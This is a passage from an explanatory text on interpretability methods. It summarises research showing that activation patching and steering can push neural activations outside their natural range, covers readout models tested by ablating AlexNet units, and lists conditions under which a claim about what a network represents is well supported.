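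In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching single units can produce activations outside the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also found unnatural activations after three common interventions on real models: adding the difference between two averages, substituting the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, and patching along learned directions.

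Whether this matters depends on the claim. If we set unit B of the made-up layer to 100, the activations are far outside their natural range, but the next layer ignores B. The test still supports the claim that the output doesn't depend on B. The danger is that an unnatural activation may switch on a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a layer with four activations, x₁ to x₄, that feed three units in the next layer:

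- Unit 1 computes 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes x₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄.

Each unit turns negative totals into zero, and the network outputs "yes" if the sum of the three is above zero. The difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show what happens when we add it to the "no" inputs.

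| Input | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "yes" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second "yes" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First "no" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second "no" | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First "no", steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second "no", steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

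Steering changes both answers to "yes", but for the first "no" input it does so only through unit 3, which none of the four natural inputs activates. The experiment seems to confirm a false account of how the network recognises "yes" inputs.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activations to the nearest mixture of the two natural "yes" activations, which is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are at zero there, so the answer returns to "no", even though both natural activations give "yes". Mixtures of natural activations can also be unnatural, like the midpoint of the line between Tuesday and Friday.

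The effects can stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the steered input gives the intended answer while a signal from elsewhere in the network is below 0.75. Above that, the network switches to a third answer. Without steering, no signal below 1 produces that answer. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

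They also propose a remedy for distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to patch by rewarding patches that produce the predicted output. In the rotated layer, this method could find (P − Q)/√2. The remedy adds a penalty on the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that should carry the same information. For example, patching "square" into the run for a red circle should produce activations that resemble those for red squares.

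In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering prediction accuracy. On artificial data, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The directions found this way also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty does not distinguish harmful departures from natural activations from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues stress that it makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

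### Specifying the readout first

Many of these problems come from vagueness about what later layers do with an activation. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle propose that researchers specify a model of the readout and then test it by perturbing the system. They reserve the term "Representation", with a capital R, for information that a system uses rather than merely encodes.

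Their demonstration uses encoding models, which predict brain responses from a weighted sum of a network's activations. They fitted two such models, both using the same layer of AlexNet, to the average response of one person's face region. One could give every unit a positive or negative weight, while the other had to use few units and only positive weights. The two predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

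For each model, the researchers then ablated the 1 per cent of AlexNet's units with the largest weights and measured the loss of accuracy for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two sets of accuracy losses had a correlation of only 0.149. Several of the classes that lost the most accuracy under the sparse, positive model, such as "trombone" and "balance beam", have photographs that contain faces. The classes that lost the most under the other model included "container ship" and "pole".

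Models that predict equally well can therefore imply quite different things about which units matter for what. The damage to pictures with faces makes the sparse model seem a more plausible account of a face region, but the demonstration covers one region in one person. The real test would be to compare the predicted damage with the effects of an actual brain injury, which the demonstration doesn't do.

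### Conditions for a supported description

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its intermediate steps. For example, both methods described earlier for reporting whether exactly one of two entries is 1 give the right answers, but a particular network may use only one of them. The paper also requires explanations to be falsifiable, so a description has to rule out some results.

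A representational gloss has good support as an account of what a network uses if it meets these conditions:

1. It says which unit, direction or curved set of activations is the vehicle, and defines the content precisely enough to decide whether any new input has it.
2. The vehicle's activation follows the content across its whole range, including for inputs that separate the content from properties that usually accompany it.
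3. It says how later layers read the vehicle, and predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out.
4. Ablating the vehicle, together with any units that duplicate it, impairs the behaviour that depends on the content more than other behaviour.
5. Patching or steering the vehicle produces the particular output that the new content calls for, and equally large changes to other units or directions do not.
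6. These effects persist in different contexts and when the altered activations stay close to natural ones.

Unit A of the made-up layer passes all the interventions for shape, but the description "square" still fails the second condition because the four inputs do not distinguish it from "has corners". Adding a triangle would distinguish the two descriptions, but no intervention on the existing inputs could.
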